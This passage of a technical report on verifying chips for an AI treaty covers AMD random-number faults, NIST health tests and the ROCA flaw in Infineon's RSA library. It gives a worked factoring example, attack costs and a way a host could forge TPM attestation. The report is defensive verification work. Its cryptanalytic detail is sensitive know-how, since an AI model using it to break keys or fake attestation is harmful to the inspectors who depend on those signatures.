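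Anvin argued that RDSEED must never fail silently, whoever makes the chip, and that the kernel should disable it widely until AMD identified which models had the fault. On 23 October, a week after Price's first post, AMD published a bulletin that catalogued the fault as CVE-2025-62626. It confirmed that the 16-bit and 32-bit forms of the instruction were faulty and the 64-bit form was not. On the cause, AMD said only that the instruction could misclassify failure as success. It rated the severity as high because an attacker with access to the machine could influence the numbers that RDSEED returned. Under a treaty, the host has that access and can create a heavy memory load whenever it likes.

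The affected products included AMD's EPYC 9005 series of server processors. Microcode for those processors was ready on 28 October, and AMD's fixes for other products followed through November and December. Computer manufacturers then had to pass each fix on to users. A contributor to the FreeBSD operating system noted that some manufacturers had not done so and that many users rarely update their BIOS.

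In the meantime, AMD suggested three workarounds: use the 64-bit form, hide RDSEED from software, or treat zero as a failure and try again. Jason Donenfeld, who works on the Linux kernel's random number generator, questioned the third. A working 16-bit RDSEED returns zero about once in 65,536 reads, but discarding those zeros loses almost no entropy. The larger risk is that the faulty chips may also return other wrong values, which this workaround would miss. AMD has not published enough about the cause for outsiders to check.

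Linux chose the second workaround. *x86/CPU/AMD* (Price, 2025) describes the fix that the kernel adopted on 28 October, which hides RDSEED on Zen 5 unless the microcode is recent enough. A single feature flag covers all three widths of the instruction, so the kernel had to hide the sound 64-bit form along with the other two. Christopher Snowhill reported in the discussion of the patch that some desktop programs then refused to start because they had been built to expect RDSEED. Donenfeld found in the source code of Qt, the toolkit behind those programs, that its random number generator tried RDSEED first and the operating system's generator only third. A kernel that mixes several sources protects only the programs that get their random numbers from it, so a reviewer has to find out which software on a chip, including the software that makes keys, uses the instructions directly.

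### Whether RDRAND was affected too

On 19 October, before AMD's bulletin, Donenfeld (2025) asked in *x86/amd* whether the Zen 5 RDSEED fault also affected RDRAND. Both instructions draw on the same noise source, so a false success could in principle have put zeros in the DRBG's seed. Donenfeld pointed out that this would be hard to detect from RDRAND's output, or even to trigger on purpose, but that the AMD team studying the fault should know whether it could happen.

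Borislav Petkov, a kernel maintainer at AMD, replied that RDRAND was not affected as far as he knew, and that the fault affected only the 16-bit and 32-bit forms of RDSEED. Donenfeld concluded that the fault did not affect the kernel's own generator on 64-bit systems. AMD's bulletin also lists only those two forms as affected.

The answer is probably right, but outsiders cannot check it. A treaty reviewer would need the manufacturer to show which internal path carries seed material to the DRBG and whether the faulty logic is on that path. If the manufacturer is on the host's side, the reviewer would need the design documents or access to the seed material on a test chip.

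### The kernel's check at start-up

Linux has its own brief test of RDRAND. The original version, by Yu and Anvin (2011), ran the instruction eight times at start-up and checked the success flag, so it would have passed Ryzen 3000, whose flag was always 1. Developers later added a comparison of the values. The kernel now disables the instruction unless at least five of the eight readings differ from the one before, which catches a generator stuck on any number.

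The test did not cover RDSEED. Hansen (2025), in *x86/rdrand*, remarked that if it had, the Cyan Skillfish fault might not have passed quality control. Paulyshka's first patch added an RDSEED check, and Intel's automated testing promptly flagged one of the company's Comet Lake machines. Petkov (2025), in *x86/rdrand*, replied that the machine was a pre-production sample and that RDSEED may fail legitimately when it runs out of entropy. The kernel's developers settled for disabling RDSEED only on the faulty AMD chip.

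Three months later Price reported the Zen 5 fault, which the broader check would have done little to catch. Even if a tenth of the readings were zero at start-up, the check would fail only if three or more of its seven comparisons matched, which would happen in roughly one start-up in 1,800. A computer that is starting up also lacks the memory load that brought out the fault.

In a more recent case, the check worked. Safonov (2026), an engineer at the network equipment maker Arista, reported in April in *x86/CPU/AMD* that RDRAND on the AMD RX-421ND, a processor in the company's switches, returned only zeros after an ordinary start-up. The kernel detected the fault and stopped using the instruction, but it did not hide RDRAND from other programs, and a short C++ program that requested random numbers crashed. The crash suggests that the instruction reported its failure properly, although the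 program Safonov used to show the zeros recorded the success flag without printing it.

The kernel should already have hidden RDRAND on this chip, which belongs to one of the two families in Lendacky's 2019 patch. When discussing that patch, however, Petkov had suggested applying it only to kernels that support sleep. He assumed that the BIOS set up RDRAND correctly at start-up because the machines "should've passed some sort of a certification". Network switches never sleep, so Arista's kernels lacked sleep support and the patch did nothing. Arista had carried a private patch for some time. Petkov (2026), in *x86/CPU/AMD*, called the behaviour weird and said that AMD was looking into the cause.

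### Two health tests and where to place them

NIST's standard for noise sources, SP 800-90B, describes two simple health tests that run continuously. The repetition count test raises an alarm when the same value comes up too many times in a row. The adaptive proportion test counts how often one value recurs within a fixed window, which is 1,024 samples for sources that output single bits and 512 for others.

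The repetition test needs a cutoff, C, the number of identical values in a row that triggers the alarm. It depends on H, the min-entropy the designer claims for each sample, and on α, the acceptable chance of a false alarm:

C = 1 + ⌈−log₂ α / H⌉

The half-brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Suppose a reviewer applies the test to 32-bit numbers from RDSEED, cautiously assumes each has 29 bits of entropy, and accepts a false alarm probability of 2⁻³⁰, or about one in a billion. Then −log₂ α is 30, and 30 divided by 29 is 1.03, which rounds up to 2. Adding 1 gives a cutoff of 3, so three identical numbers in a row raise the alarm.

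Ryzen 3000 would have failed on the third read. On Zen 5, the number of reads needed to fail depends on how often zeros appear, and 10% is a reasonable figure for the bad conditions Price created. If each successful read independently has a 10% chance of being zero, the first zero takes 10 reads on average, two in a row take (10 + 1) × 10 = 110, and three in a row take (110 + 1) × 10 = 1,110. Even if only 0.33% of calls succeeded, three in a row would take about 340,000 calls on average, which is little work for a processor.

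The repetition test can miss a fault that scatters its bad values so that three never occur in a row. The adaptive proportion test catches such faults by counting how often the first value in a window of 512 numbers appears again. With 29 bits of entropy per number, a sound chip would repeat that value at least once in about one window in a million, and at least twice in about one in two trillion. A reviewer could therefore set the test to fail at the third appearance. On a chip with 10% zeros, one window in ten would start with a zero and contain about 50 more, so the chip would fail the test within about ten windows on average, or some 5,000 reads.

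These figures apply to a test at the register. Chips run their health tests on raw bits from the noise source, where the cutoffs are much looser because each bit carries less entropy. If each raw bit carries half a bit of entropy, the same formula puts the cutoff at 61 identical bits in a row.

A test of the noise source cannot detect a fault in the steps that follow it. On Zen 5, the 64-bit form of RDSEED worked while the 16-bit and 32-bit forms failed, although all three draw on the same source. The source could have passed every health test while the logic that delivers its output mislabelled an empty reply as a number. NIST's certificate for an AMD noise source has the same limitation.

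Tests moved to the register would still miss a predictable seed, the possibility that worried Donenfeld. A reviewer therefore also needs raw samples from the noise source, which normally only the manufacturer can provide.

### What a reviewer should require

Most of the AMD faults would have shown up in a short test under the right conditions. The table lists each condition with the case that shows why it is needed.

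| Condition to test | Fault it would have exposed |
|---|---|
| Read the number as a program receives it, and record both value and flag | Ryzen 3000: all ones, reported as success |
| Read RDRAND and RDSEED in 16, 32 and 64 bits | Cyan Skillfish: only RDSEED stuck; Zen 5: only the narrower RDSEED forms |
| Read at first start-up, with sleep support on and off | RX-421ND: all zeros, in a kernel without the workaround |
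| Read again after sleep and wake-up | Older AMD chips: randomness lost until restart |
| Read with every core and most of the memory busy | Zen 5: zeros in over 10% of successful reads |
| Test every model and revision in use | Cyan Skillfish: still faulty after AMD had fixed Ryzen 3000 |
| Repeat after every fix, and check that hidden instructions are really hidden | RX-421ND: disabled in the kernel but still offered to programs |

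A million successful reads in each form is a reasonable minimum, because it makes the expected results easy to state. Over that many reads, a sound 64-bit form has about one chance in 37 million of repeating any number, and a sound 32-bit form has about one chance in 4,300 of returning a zero. A sound 16-bit form should return zero about 15 times, compared with about 100,000 times on a chip with Zen 5's fault. The reviewer should apply the same counts to every value, since a list of known bad values would miss a chip that is stuck on a different one.

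The load test is the hardest to specify. Price found one recipe that triggered the Zen 5 fault but described the conditions behind it as unknown. A chip that passes under that recipe may fail under another, so the test should vary the number of busy cores, the use of memory and the processor's temperature. It should also record the share of calls that succeed. A chip that rejects 99% of requests may be behaving correctly, but programs running on it will depend heavily on the flag.

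Servers that run virtual machines need a separate check from inside a virtual machine. During the 2019 discussion, the Xen developer Andrew Cooper warned that some programs that manage virtual machines silently discard a kernel's attempt to hide RDRAND. The kernel inside the virtual machine would then treat RDRAND as hidden even though other programs could still use it.

As far as these cases show, a design fault affects every chip with the same revision and firmware, so the inspector can test a few chips of each kind. The inspector should choose them at random and test them on its own premises, because a host that controls the computer could alter the test program or its results. This sample would miss a fault in a single chip, such as a damaged circuit, so catching those faults is left to the manufacturer's factory tests.

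A firmware update can repair RDRAND, but it does not change keys that the chip has already made. If a factory generated identity keys while the fault was present, the updated chips would pass every test in the table and still hold predictable keys. The reviewer therefore has to find out which firmware was running when the factory made the keys and repeat the tests on that version.

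## Checking how keys are built: the ROCA flaw in Infineon's RSA library

Infineon's flaw was in RSALib, the on-chip library that turned random numbers into RSA keys, so tests of the random source would not have caught it. The library built its secret primes from a formula that restricted them so tightly that an attacker could compute them from the public key. To catch a fault like this, a reviewer has to find out how a chip makes its primes and how many different primes the method can produce.

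### Why small chips build their primes

A chip that searches for a 1,024-bit prime by testing random odd numbers needs about 350 tests on average. Most of these are wasted on numbers divisible by a small prime. A third of all odd numbers are multiples of 3, for example. A designer can save time by building each candidate so that no small prime divides it. RSALib does this for every prime up to 701 at this key length, which reduces the average to about 60 tests.

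In *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, Nemec, Sys and colleagues give two other reasons for building primes. Some designers want to resist Pollard's p − 1 method, a factoring technique that works when the number just below a prime has only small factors. Others are following a FIPS 140-2 requirement that the numbers on either side of the prime each have a factor of at least 101 bits. Nemec and colleagues thought speed was Infineon's most likely motive. They were right, according to Infineon's *Background Information on software update of RSA key generation function*. The company calls its method Fast Prime and uses it when time is short. The method's foundations date from 2000, and Infineon began using it about ten years later.

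Building primes is not dangerous in itself. *Reconstructing ROCA* (Bernstein and Lange, 2017) describes a harmless version based on 210, the product of 2, 3, 5 and 7. A prime larger than 7 can leave only 48 different remainders when divided by 210, because the other 162 would make it a multiple of 2, 3, 5 or 7. A chip can pick one of the 48 at random and add a random multiple of 210. This skips the 77% of numbers that cannot be prime, and every prime above 7 remains possible.

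### RSALib's formula

RSALib gave every prime the form

p = k·M + (65537ᵃ mod M)

M is the product of the first n primes, and "mod M" means the remainder after dividing by M. The chip picks the whole numbers k and a at random. Everything else in the formula is fixed for a given key length, so primes for keys of the same length differ only in k and a. None of the primes multiplied to make M divides 65537, which is itself prime, so none of them can divide p.

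The formula restricts the primes in two ways. First, M is almost as large as p, so k must be small. Second, the powers of 65537 produce only a small fraction of the remainders that a prime could have when divided by M. In a 512-bit key, each prime has 256 bits and M is the product of the first 39 primes, which has 219 bits. This leaves 37 bits for k, and a has 62 bits. An RSALib prime therefore has at most 99 bits of entropy, whereas a random 256-bit prime would have nearly 256.

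For 2,048-bit keys, M is the product of the first 126 primes, up to 701, and has 971 bits. Each prime in the key has 1,024 bits, which leaves about 53 for k. The powers of 65537 modulo M take about 2²⁵⁶ different values before they repeat, so a contributes about 256 bits. Each prime therefore has roughly 309 bits of randomness out of 1,024.

Each prime in a 2,048-bit RSALib key has 2³⁰⁹ possible values, too many for any attacker to try. A sound chip that generated a prime from a DRBG seeded once with 256 bits of entropy would have fewer possible primes, and its keys would be safe. A reviewer who only counted bits of entropy would therefore have approved RSALib's 2,048-bit keys. Those keys are weak because an attacker can write a short formula for the prime and solve for the missing parts, which is impossible when the prime comes from a good DRBG.

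### How the public key shows which method made it

With M = 210, the same formula can be worked out by hand. Since 65537 is 312 × 210 + 17, its powers leave the same remainders modulo 210 as the powers of 17. Those remainders are 17, 79, 83, 151, 47, 169, 143, 121, 167, 109, 173 and 1, and then they repeat. RSALib's method would reach only these 12 of the 48 possible remainders.

Suppose the toy chip picks k = 1 and a = 3 for one prime, and k = 1 and a = 5 for the other. The first prime is 210 + 83 = 293 and the second is 210 + 47 = 257. The public key is their product, N = 75,301, which leaves a remainder of 121 when divided by 210. 17⁸ leaves the same remainder, because multiplying 17³ by 17⁵ adds the exponents. Every key from the toy chip leaves one of the 12 remainders, whereas an ordinary key could leave any of the 48, and anyone can check which remainder a key leaves because N is public.

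An ordinary key would pass the toy test one time in four, but a random 512-bit key would pass the real test with probability 2⁻¹⁵⁴, because RSALib reaches only about 2⁶² of the roughly 2²¹⁶ possible remainders modulo M. Checking whether one number is a power of another in modular arithmetic is usually very hard, but it is easy here because M is a product of small primes, so a computer can solve the problem in small pieces and combine the answers. The test takes microseconds. Nemec and colleagues ran it on 3 million RSALib keys without missing any, and on a million OpenSSL keys without a false alarm.

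A few of the small primes show the pattern. Bernstein and Lange noticed that a flawed key's N always leaves a remainder of 1 or 10 when divided by 11, while a sound key could leave any of 10 remainders. Divided by 37, it always leaves 1, 10 or 26, while a sound key could leave any of 36. They then divided 2,048-bit keys by the product of 2, 11, 37, 97 and 331 and found only six remainders. A sound key could leave about 11.4 million, so it would match one of the six by chance about once in 1.9 million.

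### How researchers found the formula

The discovery began with a 2016 study of RSA keys from many products, by a group that included several of the same researchers. Keys from Infineon's chips left visibly uneven remainders. Nemec and colleagues had neither RSALib's source code nor its compiled code, because the chips store the library in memory that outsiders cannot read. So they generated many keys on Infineon cards and tokens that let them export the private halves, and worked out the formula from the statistics of the primes.

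Nemec and colleagues report that they found the flaw at the end of January 2017 and told Infineon on 1 February, agreeing to wait eight months before disclosing it publicly. On 16 October they announced the flaw and released a tool that tests public keys for the pattern. They withheld the method for computing private keys until they published the full paper on 30 October.

Bernstein and Lange read the detection tool's source code without waiting for the full paper. They saw which remainders the tool looked for and guessed within a day that the primes' remainders came from powers of a fixed number. Nemec and colleagues confirmed the guess. Within a week of starting, Bernstein and Lange had attack software that worked on real Infineon keys.

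Their best guess is that capable attackers had found the flaw years before and used it quietly, since the 2016 study had published the uneven remainders. They give no direct evidence of this, but the speed of their own work makes it plausible. Under a treaty, the inspector would have to assume that a host could find and exploit such a flaw within days of any public warning.

### From the public key to the private key

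An attacker can learn from the remainder of N that each prime leaves a remainder from a particular list, but cannot learn the two primes directly. For 2,048-bit keys the list has about 2²⁵⁶ entries, far too many to try, but the attacker can shorten it by combining two ideas.

The cryptographer Don Coppersmith showed in 1996 that someone who knows half the bits of p, one of the two primes multiplied to make an RSA modulus N, can quickly compute the rest. A version of his method also finds p if the attacker knows the remainder when p is divided by some number larger than the fourth root of N. For a 2,048-bit key, that number must be at least 512 bits long.

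The second idea is that M, at 971 bits, is much larger than the 512 bits the attack needs. If p leaves a power of 65537 when divided by M, it also leaves a power of 65537 when divided by any factor of M. The attacker can therefore drop some of the small primes from M to get a smaller M′, which has fewer possible remainders.

In the toy case the fourth root of 75,301 is about 16.6, so the attacker can drop the factor 7 from 210 and use M′ = 30. The powers of 17 modulo 30 are 17, 19, 23 and 1, which cuts the list from twelve to four. Dropping 3 instead would have left all twelve, so the choice of prime matters. For 512-bit keys the best first choice is to drop 167, which shortens the list by a factor of 83 and makes M′ only 167 times smaller.

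The attacker now tries each remainder on the short list. Suppose the guess is 23. Then p = 30x + 23 for some unknown whole number x, and the calculation goes as follows:

1. The attacker gets rid of the 30. Since 30 × 17,571 = 7N + 23, multiplying x + 17,571 by 30 gives 30x + 23 plus a multiple of N. Both parts are multiples of p, so x + 17,571 must be a multiple of p too.
2. Three quantities are now multiples of p: N, x + 17,571, and x·(x + 17,571). If the attacker multiplies each of them by a whole number and adds the results, the total is also a multiple of p. The aim is to choose the multipliers so that the large numbers cancel. One choice that works is

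   3·x·(x + 17,571) − 52,712·(x + 17,571) + 12,300·N = 3x² + x − 252

3. The larger of the two primes must be more than the square root of N, which is about 274. For any x from 0 to 13, 3x² + x − 252 lies between −252 and 268. The only multiple of p that close to zero is zero itself.
4. The attacker therefore solves 3x² + x − 252 = 0 with school algebra. The only whole-number answer is x = 9, so p = 30 × 9 + 23 = 293. Dividing N by 293 gives the other prime, 257.

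Finding the multipliers in the second step is the hard part. Computers do this with lattice reduction, a technique for combining large numbers so that the results are small. For a 2,048-bit key, the computer combines 13 expressions instead of three, which takes about a fifth of a second per guess on one processor core. If the guess was wrong, the answer does not divide N, and the computer tries the next guess.

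In the toy case, a guess of 17 would also have worked, because it leads to 257. The attacker can succeed by finding either prime, because both follow the formula. The attacker can also get the sum of the two exponents from the remainder of N. At least one exponent must therefore lie in a known half of the range, so the attacker has to search only that half.

### What it costs to break a key

A smaller M′ means fewer guesses, but each guess takes longer as M′ gets close to the minimum. Nemec and colleagues looked for the best balance at each key length. The table gives their worst-case times on one core of a 2014 Intel server processor running at 3 GHz, and their estimates of what that computing would cost on rented machines or in electricity alone. On average, an attack takes half the time and money shown.

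| Key length | Size of M′ | Guesses | Time per guess | Total on one core | Rented computers | Electricity only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 bits | 141 bits | 600,000 | 0.012 seconds | 1.9 hours | $0.06 | $0.002 |
| 1,024 bits | 285 bits | 550 million | 0.015 seconds | 97 days | $76 | $1.78 |
| 2,048 bits | 553 bits | 21 billion | 0.21 seconds | 140.8 years | $40,305 | $944 |
| 3,072 bits | 784 bits | 8 × 10²⁹ | 19 minutes | 3 × 10²⁵ years | $8 × 10²⁷ | $2 × 10²⁶ |
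| 4,096 bits | 1,098 bits | 4 × 10¹⁶ | 1.1 seconds | 1.3 billion years | $366 billion | $8.6 billion |

The 2,048-bit total is an extrapolation. Nemec and colleagues broke randomly chosen 512-bit and 1,024-bit keys, but a random 2,048-bit key would have taken too long. Instead they made 137,000 keys on a vulnerable card, exported the private halves, and picked the 24 that their attack would reach soonest. Each took less than a week to break, as they had predicted. The extrapolation is reasonable because the guesses are independent and all take about the same time.

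Longer RSALib keys are not always harder to break. The library uses the same M for every length from 1,984 to 3,936 bits. At 2,048 bits the attacker needs a 512-bit M′ and can discard much of M, but at 3,072 bits the attacker needs 768 bits and has to keep most of it. RSALib switches to a much larger M at 3,968 bits, which makes 4,096-bit keys easier to attack than 3,072-bit keys. For the same reason, 2,048-bit keys are easier to break than 1,280-bit keys.

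For a treaty, the cost of breaking many keys matters more than the cost of breaking one. The search for a good M′ is done only once per key length, but the guessing must be repeated for each key. If each key took half the worst-case time, breaking 1,000 keys of 2,048 bits would cost about $20 million on rented computers, or about $0.5 million in electricity, at 2017 prices. The electricity figure assumes $0.20 per kilowatt-hour and leaves out the cost of the computers, because an attacker would spread that cost over many keys.

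Breaking the 1,000 keys would take about 70,400 years on a single core. On 100,000 cores it would take a little over eight months, or about six hours per key. A host covered by an AI agreement is likely to own large data centres already, so the electricity price is probably the better guide to its costs. It would need to break only the keys of the chips it meant to hide or swap. If those were 1,000 chips in a declared stock of 100,000, the other 99,000 could keep signing as normal.

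### Faster attacks since 2017

The cost of the attack was falling before the paper appeared. Nemec and colleagues' first version cost about $80,000 per 2,048-bit key, and they later reduced this to about $20,000, according to SecurityWeek's *Experts Find Faster Way to Exploit Infineon Chip Crypto Flaw*. Bernstein and Lange then wrote software that ran 5 to 25% faster than the published figures. Part of the gain came from Nemec and colleagues, who told them that Infineon's primes fall within a narrower range than they had assumed. Bernstein and Lange saw many other possible improvements but did not pursue them.

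In *ROCA rünnaku optimiseerimine (CVE-2017-15361)*, a University of Tartu master's thesis on optimising the attack, Produit (2019) found a larger improvement, which reduced the 140.8 years of computing to 35.2 for 90% of keys and 70.4 for the rest. He examined keys exported from one type of Infineon card. *Implementation of the ROCA attack (CVE-2017-15361)* (brunoproduit) explains that the exponent the attacker has to guess always had the same leading bit in these keys and was usually even, so an attacker could usually skip most of the work by trying even numbers with that leading bit first.

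If other Infineon products behave the same way, this would lower the cost of factoring 1,000 keys to roughly $6 million on rented computers, or $140,000 in electricity, at 2017 prices. It also means the estimate of 309 bits per prime was too high.

Better lattice reduction could lower the cost of the attack again. In *Fast Practical Lattice Reduction through Iterated Compression*, Ryan and Heninger cut the time needed to factor a 2,048-bit key, with the top 512 bits of one prime already known, from 470 core-hours to about 18. The saving may not carry over to Infineon's keys, because theirs was a single large calculation at the limit of Coppersmith's method, whereas an attack on RSALib requires billions of small ones. But a faster method for large calculations might make it worthwhile to use a smaller M′, which would require fewer guesses. Nemec and colleagues also had not tried graphics processors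 or purpose-built hardware. A reviewer should treat the published costs as upper limits.

### Which TPM keys were exposed

Of the products affected by this flaw, the TPM is the most relevant to treaty verification because it signs reports on the state of a computer. Three of its RSA keys matter here, and Infineon's TPMs did not generate them all in the same way.

| Key | What it does | How Infineon's TPMs got it | Exposed? |
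|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement key | Identifies the chip | Infineon generated it in production with a slower method | No, according to Infineon |
| Storage root key | Encrypts the other keys that the TPM keeps outside itself | The TPM generated it when somebody took ownership | Yes |
| Attestation key | Signs reports | The TPM generated it on request | Yes |

Nemec and colleagues describe what an attacker could do after factoring an endorsement key, but they do not report finding a weak one. Infineon says the endorsement key is unaffected because the company did not use Fast Prime to make it. It also says that developers writing software for a chip could use either Fast Prime or the slower method. A chip could therefore contain the library without every RSA key being weak, so a reviewer has to ask which method produced each key.

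Infineon's answer fits the other evidence. In Chromium's *Trusted Platform Module firmware vulnerability*, Google's engineers identify storage root keys and attestation keys as vulnerable, but not endorsement keys. The remedy given to users, for example in the U.S. Department of Defense's *RSA Key Generation Vulnerability Affecting Trusted Platform Modules*, was to clear the TPM so that it would generate new keys. Clearing could not have fixed a weak endorsement key, which is permanent. However, Google and the Defense Department may have relied on Infineon for this. An inspector can check independently, because the endorsement key's certificate contains its public half, and testing that for RSALib's pattern takes microseconds.

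A sound endorsement key would not have protected the attestation exchange. The certificate authority would have correctly established that the attestation key belonged to a genuine TPM and certified it. The host could then have computed the private key from the public key in that certificate and signed reports on any computer. It could have put the inspector's fresh nonce and a fingerprint of permitted firmware in those reports while running something else. Google's engineers warn of the same attack on Verified Access, the Chrome OS service that lets a company's network check that a laptop is genuine.

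The host could also attack the storage root key. A TPM has room for only a few private keys, so it encrypts the rest and the host stores them on its own disks. By factoring the storage root key alone, the host could decrypt all of these, including any attestation keys among them.

Infineon notes that an attacker first needs the public key, for instance by getting physical access to the device. That is an obstacle for a thief but not for a treaty host, which owns the machine. The inspector also has to know the public attestation key to check anything.

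Two chips from the same product line could also make keys of very different strength, depending on their firmware version. Among the 41 laptop models that Nemec and colleagues examined, Infineon TPMs with firmware up to version 3.19 made sound keys, and those with version 4.32 or later made weak ones. The sample included no versions in between, but Google lists 4.31 as vulnerable.

### The random starting point that RSALib left out

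Infineon could have made its key generation fast without making it weak. In 2006, about the time a reviewer might have looked at Fast Prime, the cryptographers Marc Joye and Pascal Paillier published a prime generator for smartcards. It resembles RSALib's but starts from a new random number r that shares no factor with M. The chip repeatedly multiplies r by a fixed number until the result leads to a prime.

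With M = 210 and 17 as the fixed number, a chip that drew r = 13 would get 13, then 11, then 187, then 29. RSALib's method can produce none of these. Because r can be any of the 48 permitted remainders, all 48 remain possible, and N modulo 210 reveals nothing about the method. Nemec and colleagues put the entropy loss from this approach at about half a bit. RSALib in effect always starts from 1, which removes about 710 bits of choice from each prime in a 2,048-bit key.

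Choosing a different fixed number would not have removed RSALib's flaw. Bernstein and Lange point out that if two or more odd primes divide M, no single number has powers that cover every permitted remainder. With M = 210, the powers of any one number cover at most 12 of the 48 permitted remainders. A reviewer who sees that a design uses only the powers of a constant can therefore reject it without testing a chip.

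The choice of constant can hide the weakness, though. Bernstein and Lange note that the powers of 2 give every non-zero remainder modulo 11, while the powers of 10 give only two. A designer who wanted weak keys could pick a number like 10 and later say that nobody had warned against it. There is no evidence that Infineon did this, but a host that makes its own chips would have a motive to. Nemec and colleagues add that small changes, such as using a constant other than 65537, would stop their test from recognising the keys but would not make them safe.

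A reviewer can detect primes built from powers of a fixed number without knowing that number. The reviewer divides many of the chip's primes by 407, which is 11 × 37, and counts the different remainders. A sound chip's primes can leave 360 remainders, while primes built from powers of one number can leave at most 180. After 3,000 keys, a sound chip would have produced almost all 360, even counting only one of the two primes in each key. The test would expose RSALib with far fewer keys, because its primes leave only six remainders.

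The reviewer needs private keys for this, which chips normally don't release. A treaty could require the manufacturer to supply sample chips that export them, like the cards Nemec and colleagues used. The same count works on public keys if both primes use the same constant, but it may not if each prime has its own.

It would be better still if the manufacturer disclosed the full method and let the reviewer feed known random numbers to a sample chip. The reviewer could then run the method on the same numbers in separate software and check that it gives the same primes. Any undisclosed shortcut would produce a mismatch, even if statistical tests could not detect it. The sample might still run different code from the chips in the host's data centre, so the reviewer would also need a way to compare the two. Evaluators had certified the library that contained Fast Prime, so a certificate cannot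 replace this check.

### Elliptic-curve keys

CERT/CC's *Infineon RSA library does not properly generate RSA key pairs* (2017) reports that the flaw affects only RSA keys that the library generated. An RSA key generated elsewhere and loaded onto the chip was safe to use, as was an elliptic-curve key generated on the chip.

A treaty could therefore avoid this type of flaw by requiring elliptic-curve identity and attestation keys. It would then depend more heavily on the random number generator, because ECDSA normally uses a random nonce for each signature. Inspectors should require chips to derive their nonces from the key and the message instead, and should check this by having a sample chip sign the same message twice. If the signatures differ, the chip is still drawing random numbers.

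## Reading the certificates: why evaluation did not find these flaws

Infineon's RSA library had held a security certificate for more than four years when Nemec and colleagues found its flaw. AMD's Zen 5 noise source had held one for 13 months when Price reported the RDSEED fault. Each certificate covered less of the chip than a buyer might assume, and reviewers can check its scope in public documents.

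### What BSI certified in Infineon's chip

The M7892 is an Infineon security chip for smartcards and similar devices. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) has certified it six times with an optional RSA library, version v1.02.013. Nemec and colleagues name that version as the likely source of the flawed keys. BSI (2015) describes the second evaluation in a 46-page report, BSI-DSZ-CC-0782-V2-2015.

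Infineon wrote the security target, the document that sets out its claims for the chip. The German laboratory TÜV Informationstechnik tested the chip, and BSI checked the laboratory's work and issued the certificate. The full security target is confidential, so outsiders have only a shortened version and BSI's report. A reviewer should look for four things in these two documents.

| What to look for | What BSI wrote in 2015 | What it means for a reviewer |
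|---|---|---|
| Target of evaluation | One chip revision, its firmware and four optional libraries, including RSA v1.02.013 | The card's operating system and applications need their own evaluation |
| Claimed functions | Among others, RSA arithmetic, elliptic-curve signatures and a physical random number generator | A function outside the claims may have had no scrutiny |
| Attack rating | The chip resists attackers with "high attack potential" | The result covers only the attacks that the evaluators considered |
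| Exclusions | BSI did not rate the strength of the cryptographic algorithms | The certificate gives no assurance that the mathematics is sound |

The chip reached EAL 6 with an added requirement on fixing flaws, higher than the EAL 5+ that Nemec and colleagues mention. The Common Criteria recommend EAL 6 for protecting high-value assets against significant risks. At that level, TÜV had to examine the design in great depth, but only for the functions in the security target.

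The certificate was valid for five years, and BSI recommended reassessing the chip regularly, for example every year, because attacks improve. Foreign governments recognise such certificates only in part. In 2015, the worldwide recognition arrangement covered this certificate only up to the requirements of EAL 4, and BSI's list of the arrangement's 26 signatories did not include China. By 2018 the limit had fallen to EAL 2. An AI treaty would therefore need its own rules on whose certificates to accept.

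### The missing step between the random number and the key

A table in BSI's 2015 report lists the chip's cryptographic functions and whether each has a security level above 100 bits, which means roughly that the best known attack takes more than 2¹⁰⁰ operations. The RSA rows cover encryption, decryption and signatures, but only the "modular exponentiation part", the step in which the chip raises a number to a power. BSI rated this part above 100 bits for keys of 1,976 to 4,096 bits.

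The table has a separate row for the random number generator, which TÜV assessed under AIS 31, BSI's rules for physical generators. It has no row for the step in which the library turned random numbers into primes.

The attack on a 2,048-bit key from this chip takes at most 140.8 years on one 3 GHz core, or about 2⁶⁴ clock cycles. A reader could easily conclude that such a key had more than 100 bits of security, but 2¹⁰⁰ cycles would be nearly 100 billion times more work. Even the library's 4,096-bit keys would take only about 2⁸⁷ cycles. BSI's verdict on the exponentiation was right for keys generated elsewhere.

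The missing row does not prove that TÜV ignored key generation. The table has no row for generating elliptic-curve keys either, although BSI lists that among the elliptic-curve library's routines. The manufacturer makes its detailed claims in the security target, and the public *M7892 B11 Security Target Lite* has a separate section on RSA. Infineon says in its statement on the flaw that BSI certified the software function containing Fast Prime, and that the certification process found no mathematical weakness. The laboratory may therefore have looked at the code, but BSI's report gives no estimate of how hard the resulting keys were to guess.

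### Four possible reasons for the miss

Nemec and colleagues write that Infineon supplied the library only as object files, even for certification. Object files contain compiled code, which is much harder to read than the source. BSI confirms that customers received the library in this form. But it confirms that the chip met every requirement of EAL 6. At that level, the developer has to show evaluators the source code of the claimed security functions.

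Both accounts could be true. Companies that build a finished card on Infineon's chip need a further evaluation, which BSI calls a composite evaluation. The laboratory doing it relies on a summary of the chip's evaluation and would normally have only the compiled library. This could explain why later evaluators missed the flaw, but probably not why TÜV did. An evaluator with the source code would have seen a short formula that correctly produced primes, but would still have had to know or guess that Coppersmith's method could exploit it.

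Another possible reason is that BSI accepted a prime generation method that Infineon had designed itself. BSI's later assessment of Infineon's replacement library supports this, because it lists "n/a" as the standard that RSA key generation followed (BSI 2018). Even after the flaw became public, BSI did not require a published method. Requiring one would have stopped RSALib at the start, or forced Infineon to publish the formula so that cryptographers could attack it.

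Critics of certification also argue that evaluators give manufacturers credit for secrecy. Laboratories score an attack by the time, expertise, equipment, access and knowledge of the design it needs, so an attack that depends on confidential documents counts as harder. TÜV used the smartcard version of this method. But if TÜV had thought of this attack, it would have had no grounds for giving that credit, because Nemec and colleagues worked out the formula without any code or design documents. Secrecy did more harm by keeping other cryptographers from reviewing the key generation method for years.

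The best-supported explanation is that evaluators were testing for other problems. BSI lists the RSA library's protections against three kinds of attack, all of which try to extract a key while the chip is using it. In two of them the attacker measures the chip's power consumption, and in the third the attacker disturbs the calculation to cause errors that reveal information about the key. BSI also describes six categories of tests by Infineon, from early checks of the manufacturing process to a functional test of every chip, but does not mention a statistical study of the keys.

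A functional test would normally check that a key's primes are prime and that the key can sign. RSALib's keys pass both checks. TÜV's detailed report is confidential, so it is unclear whether TÜV sampled any keys, but it evidently did not count the keys' remainders after division by small primes. By the next evaluation, in 2017, this method was no longer obscure, because the 2016 study of RSA keys had used it.

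### Did the certificate promise more than this?

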